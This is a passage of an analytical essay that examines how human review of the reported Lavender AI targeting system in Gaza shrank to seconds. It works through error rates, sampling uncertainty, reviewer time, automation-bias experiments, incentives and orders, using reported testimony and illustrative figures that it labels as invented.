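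### The time available for each name

The time that reviewers can give each nomination follows from a simple formula:

time per nomination = (number of reviewers × hours each one works) ÷ number of nominations

If the number of nominations doubles and nothing else changes, reviewers have half as much time for each. Suppose the invented list has just enough reviewers to spend 30 minutes on each of the 12,470 names above the strict threshold. When the list grows to 28,700, the same reviewers have 13 minutes for each name, while the share of wrong names they need to catch rises from under 4% to more than 16%.

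The strict list would have contained 470 wrong names with no review at all. Just to match that, reviewers of the looser list would have to reject 4,230 of its 4,700 wrong names, or 90%. They are unlikely to achieve that with less time and thinner files.

Lavender's list reportedly peaked at 37,000 names. The table shows what it would take to check all of them once at B.'s speed, at half an hour each, and at the shortest and longest review times in the Washington Post's report. The last column assumes that reviewers work ten hours a day for 35 days and do nothing else.

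| Time per name | Total work | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 53 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 529 |

At 20 seconds per name, one analyst could get through the entire list in three weeks. At five hours each, the list would take more than 500 full-time analysts, and the old procedure for senior commanders may well have taken longer than five hours. So the officers are believable when they say the army could not investigate tens of thousands of people as it had once investigated a few dozen. But half an hour each would have taken about 53 people, which seems within the means of an army in the middle of a major mobilisation.

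B. did dozens of short checks a day, and they filled only a small part of his shift. This also suggests that the length of the list, though it explains why the army gave up the full investigation, does not explain why the check that replaced it was so short.

The intelligence source who defended the practice said that in war there is no time to investigate every target, and that with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The second reason is about how much the army thought the check was worth. Saving the long checks for senior commanders makes some sense, because the army was prepared to kill far more civilians to reach one. But commanders are also the people an intelligence service is most likely to have identified already, so this approach gave the longest checks to the names that were probably least in doubt.

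Generating targets quickly creates a need to authorise them quickly only if commanders insist on using the names as fast as the system supplies them. An army could let a machine nominate 37,000 people, pick out the 1,000 who matter most and examine those for as long as it liked. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* therefore overstates the connection when it claims that rapid generation of targets brings a need for rapid authorisation. In the same article, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch makes a point that fits this better, saying that how people use these systems is also a problem and that those are human decisions.

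### What checking for a man could catch

In the 20 seconds, which covered only the identity check, B. checked just whether the target was male. He said that it doesn't take long to tell whether a voice is male or female, so he was apparently listening to the person who used the phone. He assumed the machine had made a mistake if he heard a woman, and the name could go forward if he heard a man.

We should expect most of the people wrongly nominated to be men. The software looks for people who resemble known militants, all or nearly all of whom are male, so habits and contacts common among men in Gaza will tend to raise men's scores. Suppose that 2% of the 4,700 wrong names on the invented list are women. A reviewer who checks only whether the voice is a man's, and never mishears, rejects those 94 and approves the other 4,606. He catches 2% of the errors, and precision rises from 83.6% to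 83.9%.

A check is useful if wrong names fail it much more often than right ones. Here all the right names pass and so do 98% of the wrong ones, so a reviewer who hears a man's voice has learned almost nothing about whether he is a militant. More time would not have helped, because a reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each name and still asked only whether the voice was male would reject the same 94 people.

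The army could have caught some of the phones that had changed hands by listening for an unfamiliar voice, but it would have needed an earlier recording of the suspect and some confidence about who was speaking in it, and it had not been following most of these men. Listening for a child's voice would have been easier. One source said that Lavender also marked some minors, because operatives were usually over 17 but the system did not require it.

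### When the target comes home

"Where's Daddy?" and similar programs, which according to +972 Magazine followed thousands of people at once, sent alerts when targets came home. These alerts added a deadline, because a man who has come home may go out again, so decisions must follow one another more quickly.

In the formula, the hours are now those in which the target is likely to stay put, and the nominations are all the people who come home in that period. People don't come home evenly through the day. Suppose 300 alerts come in between six and ten in the evening, with ten officers on duty. An officer has eight minutes per alert to mark the house, choose a munition and look at the collateral damage estimate. If the same 300 alerts were spread over a ten-hour shift, the officer would have 20 minutes for each. A unit with enough people for an average hour can still be badly short of them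 in the evening.

Alerts cut into the time for a second look. They did not necessarily shorten the voice check, which in the magazine's account took place before the tracking system had located the man. Once a name was in the tracker, B. said, the person became a target as soon as he was at home. An officer who doubted the identification would have had to say so while the chance to strike was running out, and probably while other alerts were waiting.

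The urgency was not always real, however. In the case that led one source to come forward, seven hours passed between the alert and the bomb. Another officer told +972 Magazine that they sometimes rechecked the target's location, and at other times reasoned that he had been at home in the last few hours and could be bombed. Officers in such cases had time to recheck the man's location, and perhaps his identity, but were not required to.

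### Whether more reviewers would have kept the check long

A defender of the army could answer that a longer list need not lead to hasty review, because an army can add reviewers as it adds names. The arithmetic supports this. The figure of 15,000 targets in 35 days works out to about 430 a day. At half an hour each, that is 215 hours of work, which 22 people could do in ten-hour shifts. The number of strikes is therefore compatible with the army's statement that it examines each target individually. The army also did add people. Two of the sources, B. and D., were drafted immediately after 7 October, and B. served in a target operations room.

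Yossi Sariel, the Unit 8200 commander, complained of the human bottleneck in his 2021 book. He wrote that however many people an army assigned to producing targets in wartime, they still could not produce enough per day. He was arguing for a machine, and by producing targets he meant the whole job, including finding them. Searching through 2.3 million residents for unknown militants is far more work than checking a name somebody has already put forward, so his argument is a reason to automate the search. It isn't much of a reason to cut the check to seconds, given that about 53 people could have spent half an hour on every name.

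Recruiting more reviewers doesn't guarantee good ones, though. A person who reviews intelligence on Gaza needs to follow conversations in Arabic and know what is normal for the people he is listening to. The Washington Post's source complained of poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division, which can happen when an army expands such work in a hurry. Extra staff also don't supply the missing files on junior militants. Fifty more analysts can each spend half an hour on a name, but if nobody gathers new intelligence, they will spend much of that time rereading the data that produced the score.

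The differences Kingsley found between units are the nearest thing to a test. The careful and lax units were fighting the same war under the same government, so general pressure for targets cannot by itself have caused the shorter check. Nobody has published how many analysts each unit had for each name. If the careful units had more, that would support the staffing argument; otherwise, the difference would lie in what their commanders asked for.

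The length of the list was not fixed. One officer told +972 Magazine that he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that it seemed a serious decision in retrospect, and that such decisions were not made at high levels. At 20 seconds a name, his addition made less than seven hours of work for the reviewers, compared with 600 hours at half an hour a name, or twelve weeks for one person working 50 hours a week.

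If officers add names whenever the attacks slow down, extra reviewers will clear the list faster and officers will add the next batch sooner. The number of approvals will rise, but the time spent on each will stay the same. Adding reviewers lengthens each check only if someone also limits the number of names or sets a minimum amount of work for each one.

The same is true of the time that software saves. RUSI says machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions by combining intelligence into a rigorous picture of each potential target. An army that used it this way would keep its list short and spend the saved hours examining the files. B. said the automatic process saved a lot of time. Another officer, describing the work on junior militants, said that after the air force reported it had bombed the building, the officers moved straight on to the next target.

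## How an average error rate can replace checking each case

B. explained the short check by saying that Lavender was usually right, and a test had supported that view. According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war, around 21 October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had nominated. They concluded that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence.

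The army therefore expected mistakes. One source told the magazine that there was no zero-error policy and that officers treated errors statistically. An officer who was unsure whether the machine was right about a particular man was supposed to go ahead, because he knew it was right on average.

### What the test measured

+972 Magazine does not say which of its six sources described the test. Nobody has published the sample, the checkers' instructions or their results. RUSI and Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), a legal analysis by Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer, both repeat the 10% error rate, but they take it from the magazine and so do not confirm it. The army told the magazine that it examines each target individually. If so, it would have had little use for an average error rate.

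If the description is accurate, the staff sampled from the right group, because measuring the precision of a list requires drawing names from that list. Testing Lavender on known militants would have shown how many of them it could find, but not how many other people it nominated.

The magazine is less clear about what the checkers counted as an error. In one passage it says the test measured whether people belonged to Hamas. In another it says 10% of the people marked for killing were not members of Hamas's armed wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran a government. Suppose a sample of 300 contained 240 fighters, 30 employees of the Hamas government and 30 people with no link to either. Lavender would be 90% correct if any link to Hamas counted, and 80% correct if only fighters did. One source raised two other awkward cases, a man who helps Hamas but takes no salary from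 it, and a man who has left the group. We don't know whether the checkers counted such people as correct nominations or as errors.

They must also have been unable to decide about some people, since the army had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war. Suppose they confirmed 225 of the 300 names, found 25 to be wrong and could not settle the other 50. Leaving out the unsettled names gives a precision of 90%, but the true figure for the whole sample could be from 75%, if all 50 were wrong, to 92%, if all 50 were right.

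The checkers could make mistakes too. If they saw Lavender's score, or relied on the same phone data that had produced it, they may have accepted some of its errors. If they accepted half of the wrong names and rejected none of the right ones, a measured error rate of 10% would mean a real rate of 20%. Rejecting real militants would have made Lavender look less accurate than it was.

### What a sample of several hundred can support

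Even a perfect check of a random sample leaves some uncertainty, because another sample would have contained different people. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct names in the sample and n is the number of names in it. The magazine gives no exact sample size, but with 300 names and 90% correct, the margin is 3.4 percentage points either way, so the range runs from 86.6% to 93.4%. A range calculated this way will include the true figure for about 95 samples in every 100.

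If the list of 37,000 people was as accurate as the one the staff had tested, a 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700 wrong names, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 with the margin of error. A sample of 1,200 would have halved that margin, but it would not have corrected for a loose definition of Hamas membership or for checkers who leaned towards the machine's answer. Either of these could shift the result by more than the original margin of 3.4 points.

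A figure like this is useful for predicting how many names on a list are wrong. It is much less useful for judging one name, because errors may be concentrated among certain people. B. said that militants often passed their phones to a son, an older brother or some other man, and Common Dreams quotes him as saying, "These were most of the mistakes caused by Lavender." Here is an invented list of 1,000 names that fits both his remark and the 90%:

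| | Names | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone recently changed hands | 100 | 55 | 45% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 45 | 95% |
| Whole list | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

An officer who has reason to think that a phone has changed hands should no longer believe that the name is 90% likely to be right, because on these numbers it is more likely to be wrong. If analysts could pick out the 100 doubtful phones, for instance by noticing that a phone was now at a different address overnight, they could spend half an hour on each. This would take 50 hours and cover more than half of the errors on the list. An army that knows only the average cannot direct its checks in this way, although the staff who examined the sample would have been well placed to record what the wrong names had in common.

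The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israel routinely ran its AI systems at as low as 80% confidence that a target was legitimate. This could be consistent with the 90% figure. If 80% was the minimum for getting onto a list, and the names were spread evenly between 80% and 100%, the average would be 90%, but about one in five of the names just above the minimum would still be wrong. This assumes that names given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, which would also have to be tested.

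### How the figure goes out of date

The test covered the names Lavender was producing in October 2023. The 90% figure no longer applied once officers lowered the threshold. It could also become outdated even if the settings stayed the same, because the war changed how people in Gaza lived.

Changing phones often could reportedly raise a person's score, but a source told +972 Magazine that Palestinians change phones all the time during a war. They lose contact with their families, give a phone to a friend or a wife, or lose it. He said that nobody could fully rely on the automatic mechanism that matches phone numbers to people.

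Suppose, to use invented figures, that before the war 40% of militants and 4% of other people changed phones often. The habit would be ten times as common among militants, so it would be a strong clue. If the war raised those shares to 80% and 60%, the habit would be only a third more common among militants, and a system that still treated it as a strong clue would raise the scores of many civilians. The engineers may have adjusted Lavender for such changes, but RUSI found no indication of any process for correcting the model while the army was using it.

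Other targeting software has a similar weakness. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in conflicts, reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, an American system that looks for targets in satellite images, video and radar. It adds that Maven's accuracy can drop in deserts where the weather abruptly changes the landscape. A test in clear weather would be a poor guide to how well Maven works in snow.

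The remedy is to repeat the test. If analysts spent half an hour on each name, checking a new sample of 300 every week would take 150 hours, or three people working 50 hours each. These checks would miss some small changes but would clearly show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. The officers described only the one sample. Follow-up after strikes could also have shown that more of the names were wrong, but the officers said the army had dropped it for junior suspects.

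### From the right name to the right house

The 90% figure concerned whether a person had a link to Hamas. Officers also had to locate him before a strike, which was a separate source of error. The legal article *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that they are accurate, and divides the process into stages. An army decides which groups it may lawfully attack, classifies people as members or non-members, and then identifies and locates each member. A mistake at any stage can kill civilians, even if the army was careful at the others. During the Kosovo war, for example, the attackers struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because they mistook it for another building.

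Nobody has published how often the army bombed a house when the target was not inside. Assume that 80% of targets are at home when the bomb falls and that this has nothing to do with whether Lavender was right about them. The strike then finds a real militant in 90% × 80% = 72% of cases. For 1,000 strikes, the result would be:

| | At home | Somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Militant | 720 | 180 |
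| Not a militant | 80 | 20 |

In 280 of the 1,000 strikes, no targeted militant is in the house. In 180 of these, the intelligence about the man was correct, but the people in danger are his family, neighbours or whoever else has moved in.

The two kinds of error may well be connected. One source said a target would sometimes be at home earlier and then spend the night elsewhere, for example underground. A civilian who does not know he is on a list has less reason to do this, so the people Lavender wrongly marked may have been easier to find at home than the militants. If all the wrongly marked people were at home, and the overall figures stayed at 90% and 80%, only 70% of strikes would find a militant. At the other extreme, if everyone at home was a militant, the share would be 80%.

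The army had at least one way to reduce the second kind of error. A soldier told the Washington Post that it obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. He said the matches appeared to be accurate. Some soldiers still worried that nobody was confirming whether these people were still active in the organisation. A correct match shows that the man in the house is the man in the database, but it does not show whether he was listed by mistake.

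### Whether people would have made fewer mistakes

A defender of the army's approach can reply that human analysts are wrong too, and that 10% should be compared with their error rate, not with zero. B. made a version of this argument when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. He added that the machine did its work coldly, which made it easier. The army told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, describe reducing human error as one of the standard claims for such systems, though they question these claims.

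It is fair to ask how Lavender's error rate compares with that of analysts doing the same job. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses AI must produce more false nominations than one that relies on people alone. If Lavender made fewer mistakes than analysts, relying on analysts alone would endanger more civilians per target.

Nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts identifying junior militants, so we can't say whether Lavender did better. The nearest evidence concerns other software. Two people told the Washington Post about an audit in which a language-processing tool proved less accurate than a human officer would have been. Former leaders also said that some of the army's Arabic tools failed to interpret important slang. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army who thinks Western militaries must embrace AI, told the newspaper that AI was a game-changer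 for pace but that he did not think it was one for quality. None of this evidence measures Lavender's accuracy, but it doesn't support the idea that the software had already become more accurate than the analysts.

The sample check could not have shown that Lavender was more accurate than the staff, because it used the staff's own judgement as the standard. Whenever Lavender's result differed from theirs, they counted it as Lavender's error, even if they were the ones who were mistaken. To compare the two, the army would have had to give the same names to analysts who could not see the scores, and then check both sets of results against independent evidence, such as captured membership records.

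Even if Lavender were clearly more accurate than human analysts, that wouldn't settle whether to drop the human check, because the army could use both. Suppose that analysts working alone choose the wrong person 20% of the time, while Lavender is wrong 10% of the time. If a reviewer then rejects half of Lavender's errors and none of its correct nominations, only 5.3% of the approved names are wrong. The army would therefore do best to let Lavender nominate people and keep the reviewer, even though he would be worse than Lavender at finding militants on his own.

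B.'s point about the grieving soldier is also a better argument for letting a machine nominate people than for skipping the review. A soldier who wants revenge might well put innocent men on a list he compiles himself. As a reviewer, he can only approve or reject names the machine has already chosen. If anger leads him to approve all of them, the result is no worse than having no review.

Comparing error rates also leaves out the number of people involved. If analysts had been wrong about one in five people on a pre-war list of 50 senior commanders, they would have listed ten people wrongly. A system with half that error rate wrongly lists 3,700 people out of 37,000. The lower error rate does not make the longer list safer for civilians overall, so the army would have to justify the longer list by military need. It could truthfully say that it had many more enemies to fight in this war.

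### A duty owed to each person

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Wolf thinks this rule probably binds all parties to armed conflicts as customary law. In Verfassungsblog, Wiese and Langer argue that people at every level keep this duty. In their view, engineers must choose training data carefully, commanders must supervise how soldiers use the system, and soldiers must verify the targets. They say commanders may have breached the duty by giving general approval to Lavender's lists, and they question whether a 20-second check was enough to verify a target.

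The officer who defended the minimal checks said that with junior militants one had to accept the margin of error, the risk of killing civilians and sometimes attacking by mistake, and "live with it" afterwards. But the people who accept these errors are mostly not the people killed by them. Lavender's accuracy about nine other men does not protect a man it has wrongly marked.

A serious answer to this objection is that all evidence about who is a militant is uncertain, including evidence about a particular person. An analyst can misunderstand an intercepted call, and an informant can lie. Even a uniform is what Wolf calls a proxy feature, a sign that usually accompanies army membership but does not itself make someone a lawful target. If an army may attack based on intercepts that are right nine times out of ten, it seems arbitrary to forbid it to attack based on scores that are right equally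 often.

This answer is partly right, because a score is based on a man's own contacts and movements and so is evidence about him as an individual. But the 90% describes the whole list, and it would be the same whether the next man on it were a militant or a baker. It helps an officer decide how far to trust the score, but it doesn't show whether the man's file contains something that would change the officer's mind, such as a call in which he talks about his job at the bakery. The same problem arises when an officer acts on an intercept without looking at contrary evidence he could easily have seen. So the dispute is less about statistics than about how much further an officer has to look once he has one fairly good piece of evidence.

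Wolf argues that the duty to take "feasible" precautions covers those whose benefit to civilians outweighs their military disadvantage, not every possible precaution. On this reading, an attacker needs an average error rate to estimate the benefit. At half an hour per name, checking 37,000 people takes 18,500 hours. If 10% of the names are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, they spare 1,850 people, or one for every ten hours of work, not counting anyone who lives with them. If only 1% of the names were wrong, the same check would take 100 hours for each person spared.

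Wolf's own example follows the same pattern. Halving the errors matters far more when two in ten nominations are wrong than when one in 100 is. By this reasoning, the 10% error rate that reportedly persuaded the army to relax the check was a rather strong reason to keep it. The case for keeping it is stronger still because the law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, a rule that Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, cites in its discussion of Lavender.

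The officer's other argument was that there is no time in war to investigate every target. Time does matter militarily, and a soldier under fire cannot spend half an hour checking a target. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. Most of the men on Lavender's list were suspects whom the army planned to bomb at home, so the army largely controlled the schedule.

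### Trusting the tool and dropping the check

An average can settle whether a tool is good enough to use. If nine in ten people on a list are militants, an analyst who starts with that list will waste little time. One person familiar with the work told the Washington Post that analysts were supposed to start with Lavender and then do the intelligence work. He said they cut that work in half at the beginning of the war, which he thought acceptable, but "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

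To justify dropping the full check, the army would need to know how many wrong names the check was catching, and so how many more people it would wrongly approve without it. Lavender's precision does not measure this. If a list is 90% correct, reviewers could still catch nearly all of its errors or none of them, and dropping the review would add no wrongful approvals only if they were catching none.

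The sample check provided some of this evidence, and it supported keeping the review. Staff examined several hundred names by hand and found that about one in ten was wrong, so manual examination could expose wrong names. The same method might have caught fewer errors across the whole list if the checkers were unusually skilled or had far more time than an ordinary reviewer. But it worked in the check that the army reportedly took as permission to stop examining the intelligence.

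Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that a military should test the model together with its data, its operators, the chain of command and the pace at which they work. The military should also have to prove before deployment that the combination can comply with the law. For Lavender, testers could have mixed names whose status the army already knew into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewers. After a few days, they would count how many of the known civilians the reviewers had approved as targets. They could run the test once with the full examination and once with only the check for a man's voice, then compare the results to see how many more people were wrongly approved with the shorter check.

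The reported sample could not show this, because the staff drew it while Lavender was still an aid to analysts, before the army changed the procedure. Senior commanders may not even have known which names the 90% applied to. Former officials told the Washington Post that intelligence reports did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," one of them said, and he doubted even the person preparing the report knew the difference.

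## Why reviewers agree with a machine: bias, incentives and orders

B. told +972 Magazine that in these checks he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." An officer can end up in that position because he trusts the machine too much, because he has something to lose and nothing to gain from checking carefully, or because his superiors have told him to approve. RUSI suspects a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and ordinary fatigue. That may well be right, except that B.'s checks took up too little of his shift to have worn him out by themselves. To fix the problem, an army would still need to know how much each cause contributed, because retraining officers does little good if they were obeying an order.

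### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people either to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Reviewers of Lavender's nominations could only make the first kind of mistake, because they were never shown the militants it failed to flag.

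Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In some rounds they got no advice. In the others, they then received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, and also varied whether the teammate had been extensively tested or was still in training.

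People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. With AI advice, the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge come closest to the right balance. However, half the recommendations were correct, so changing an answer could mean correcting a mistake.

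A later experiment separated good advice from bad. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against a guide to the shapes of wings and tails. When the AI was wrong, a cadet had an 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. A member of the public had an 18.2% chance. (The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, but these seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.)

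The cadets resisted bad advice much better than the public did, possibly because of their military training. But they were also better at the task from the start, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft. The public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. More of the cadets had studied science or engineering, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public, when AI tools were more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training made the difference.

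The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), but this made little difference to the public. B. and his colleagues knew of a test that had found Lavender 90% accurate. It is sensible to trust a tested tool more, but an officer who has learned to respect test results might defer to Lavender more readily than an untrained person would.

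Experienced professionals can do far worse than the cadets. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale with help from what they believed was an AI system. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten images but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
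|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Because the study used no real AI, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice. The table also compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

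A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does make that comparison. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 63.3% of readings without the AI's finding and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers gave an all-clear in 63.3% both times. With only 30 readings in each group, the exact figures are unreliable, but both studies suggest that people who know the material well are better at holding on to their own judgement.

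Reviewers may agree with a machine partly because they look less carefully once they have seen its output. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study that tracked where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly cleared an image, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at those images.

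### Why a machine that is usually right is harder to check

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This suggests that people stay more alert when they have seen the machine fail. But the finding compares steady performance with variable performance, so it doesn't quite test whether people miss rare errors more often than common ones.

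B. had little chance to see Lavender fail. If 10% of the names were wrong, an officer who checked 50 a day would have been given about five wrong ones. The voice check would have exposed almost none of them, and by the officers' account no follow-up after the strikes revealed the rest. Lavender would therefore have looked more accurate to him than it was. "At first, we did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused," he told the magazine, but at some point the officers came to rely on it. One would expect automation bias to develop this way, although B. may also have been describing a change in the rules.

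The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. Algorithm aversion can have equally serious consequences in war. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

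Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was far more common than bias in their own experiment. They count 44.4% of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, and 45.1% of the public's, as rejections of correct advice. These figures are almost certainly too high. Only about half of those rounds contained correct advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations to reach them. Kahn and colleagues seem to count a rejection whenever someone kept their first answer, even though many of these people had presumably been right already. The researchers concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

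Some of what researchers call automation bias may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice made participants less accurate under either label. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were most likely to change their answers when the advice came from a well-trained human analyst. A colleague could not have produced a list of 37,000 names, but an Israeli officer might have approved a trusted colleague's list just as readily as the machine's.

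In all these experiments, participants could look at the aircraft or the scan for themselves, whereas B. had only a name and a voice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and a reviewer can't discount information he has never seen. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the units in which analysts still read the intelligence, and they can't show why other units stopped requiring analysts to read it.

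### When a careful check is worth the trouble

A reviewer might skip a check without having any illusions about the machine. For an organisation that bears all the consequences, checking a nomination pays when:

error rate × catch rate × cost of a wrong approval > cost of checking

At a 10% error rate, a half-hour check that catches 50% of errors finds one wrong name for every ten hours of work. The check is worthwhile if approving the wrong person is worse than losing ten hours of an analyst's time, and hardly anyone would deny that it is. Even if only one name in 1,000 were wrong, the same check would take 1,000 hours to catch each error, or about 20 weeks of one analyst's work.

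The short check can pass the same test. Suppose that listening for a man's voice takes 20 seconds and catches 2% of the errors. At a 10% error rate, it takes just under three hours of work to catch each error, which is less than the half-hour review needs. But 98% of the wrong names would still get through, which an army might overlook if it judged efficiency only by the time spent per error caught. It would be sensible to do both checks, since the time each takes is small compared with the value of a life.

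A reviewer who considers only the consequences for himself gains from catching an error only if somebody would otherwise have discovered it and held him responsible. Checking takes time, and he may be blamed for holding things up. The table uses invented numbers, all converted into hours of the reviewer's or the army's time. It keeps the 10% error rate and the half-hour check that catches half the errors. The first row values a wrongful death at 1,000 hours, which is deliberately far too low, to show that even then the check saves much more than the time it takes.

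| Who is deciding | Expected gain from one check | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|
| The army, if a wrong approval costs it 1,000 hours | 50 hours | 30 minutes |
| A reviewer with a 1% chance of discovery and a penalty worth 100 hours | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The same reviewer, if superiors also blame him for delay | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| The same reviewer, blamed for delay but with a 50% chance of discovery | 2.5 hours | 1 hour |

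The machine is the same in every row. The reviewer in the second and third rows may know exactly how often Lavender is wrong and still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. In the last row he checks, although his superiors are still impatient, because he now expects someone to find his mistakes. The army reportedly ended the follow-up on junior suspects, which gave its reviewers less reason to check.

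A careful reviewer will also reject some real militants. Suppose he wrongly rejects 5% of the correct names. Out of 100 names, he then rejects five of the ten wrong ones and four or five of the 90 correct ones. If commanders complain about every militant he lets go, and nobody learns about the civilians he spares, rejecting names can only get him into trouble. After 7 October an officer could easily imagine being blamed for sparing someone who went on to kill Israelis.

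Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. This should make an officer reluctant to approve a strike he has doubts about. But the officers said their superiors shouted at them for having too few targets, which made refusal the riskier choice.

The officers thought about more than their careers. A reviewer with a conscience feels guilty about a mistake even if nobody punishes him. But he has to know about the mistake, and without follow-up he often would not.

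The intelligence source who thought junior militants were not worth an officer's time was weighing the army's interests rather than his own. His reasoning confuses the value of a target with the harm done by an error. If Lavender has marked a baker by mistake, killing him is just as wrong whether the system classified him as a private or a brigade commander.

The army saved on bombs for the same reason. C. told the magazine that officers did not want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people. The sources said that the army preferred to use unguided bombs against alleged junior militants. These bombs can bring down a whole building on the people inside, which made a wrong approval more dangerous for civilians and gave the army more reason to check the junior militants' names.

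Incentives and automation bias are partly connected. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that an AI's explanations reduce overreliance when checking its answer is easier than doing the task oneself. So people's trust in a machine depends partly on how much work it takes to question it. Dratsch, who led the mammography study, told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their decisions can also reduce the bias. His experiment did not test this, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says the strength of the bias appears to vary with accountability.

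### Whether reviewers were following orders

Both explanations assume that the reviewer was free to decide how carefully to look. Kahn and colleagues question this in a footnote, writing that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. If so, the reviewers were carrying out a policy and had not been misled by the machine.

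The first half of this objection is weaker than the second. The footnote relies on the Washington Post's investigation, but the Post heard about periods when reviewers checked only the target's sex as well as about longer reviews, so its evidence does not rule out the short check. The footnote's alternative is also compatible with a short check, since commanders who had accepted a certain error rate could have decided for that reason that a few seconds were enough.

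The testimony considerably supports the second half. The sources said that after the general approval of Lavender's lists, officers were "essentially asked to treat that as an order" when the system classified someone as a militant. B. called the short check a protocol, and said that officers did not have to review Lavender's assessments independently because the army wanted to save time and produce targets without hindrance. The Post also reported that the army changed its rules to require one piece of human intelligence instead of two.

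An officer working under such a rule could suspect that one name in three was wrong and still be following procedure when he approved them all. Replacing him with a more sceptical officer would change nothing unless the new officer was prepared to disobey. Kahn and colleagues accept this in their conclusion. They write that if standard procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the responsibility lies with senior military decisions and not with the individual operator's bias.

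If the army's rules were as it describes them, the officers who approved names based on Lavender's output alone were breaking those rules, and we would need bias or incentives to explain why. The explanation that Kahn and colleagues offer therefore puts less of the responsibility on the reviewers, and more on their commanders, than the army's account does.

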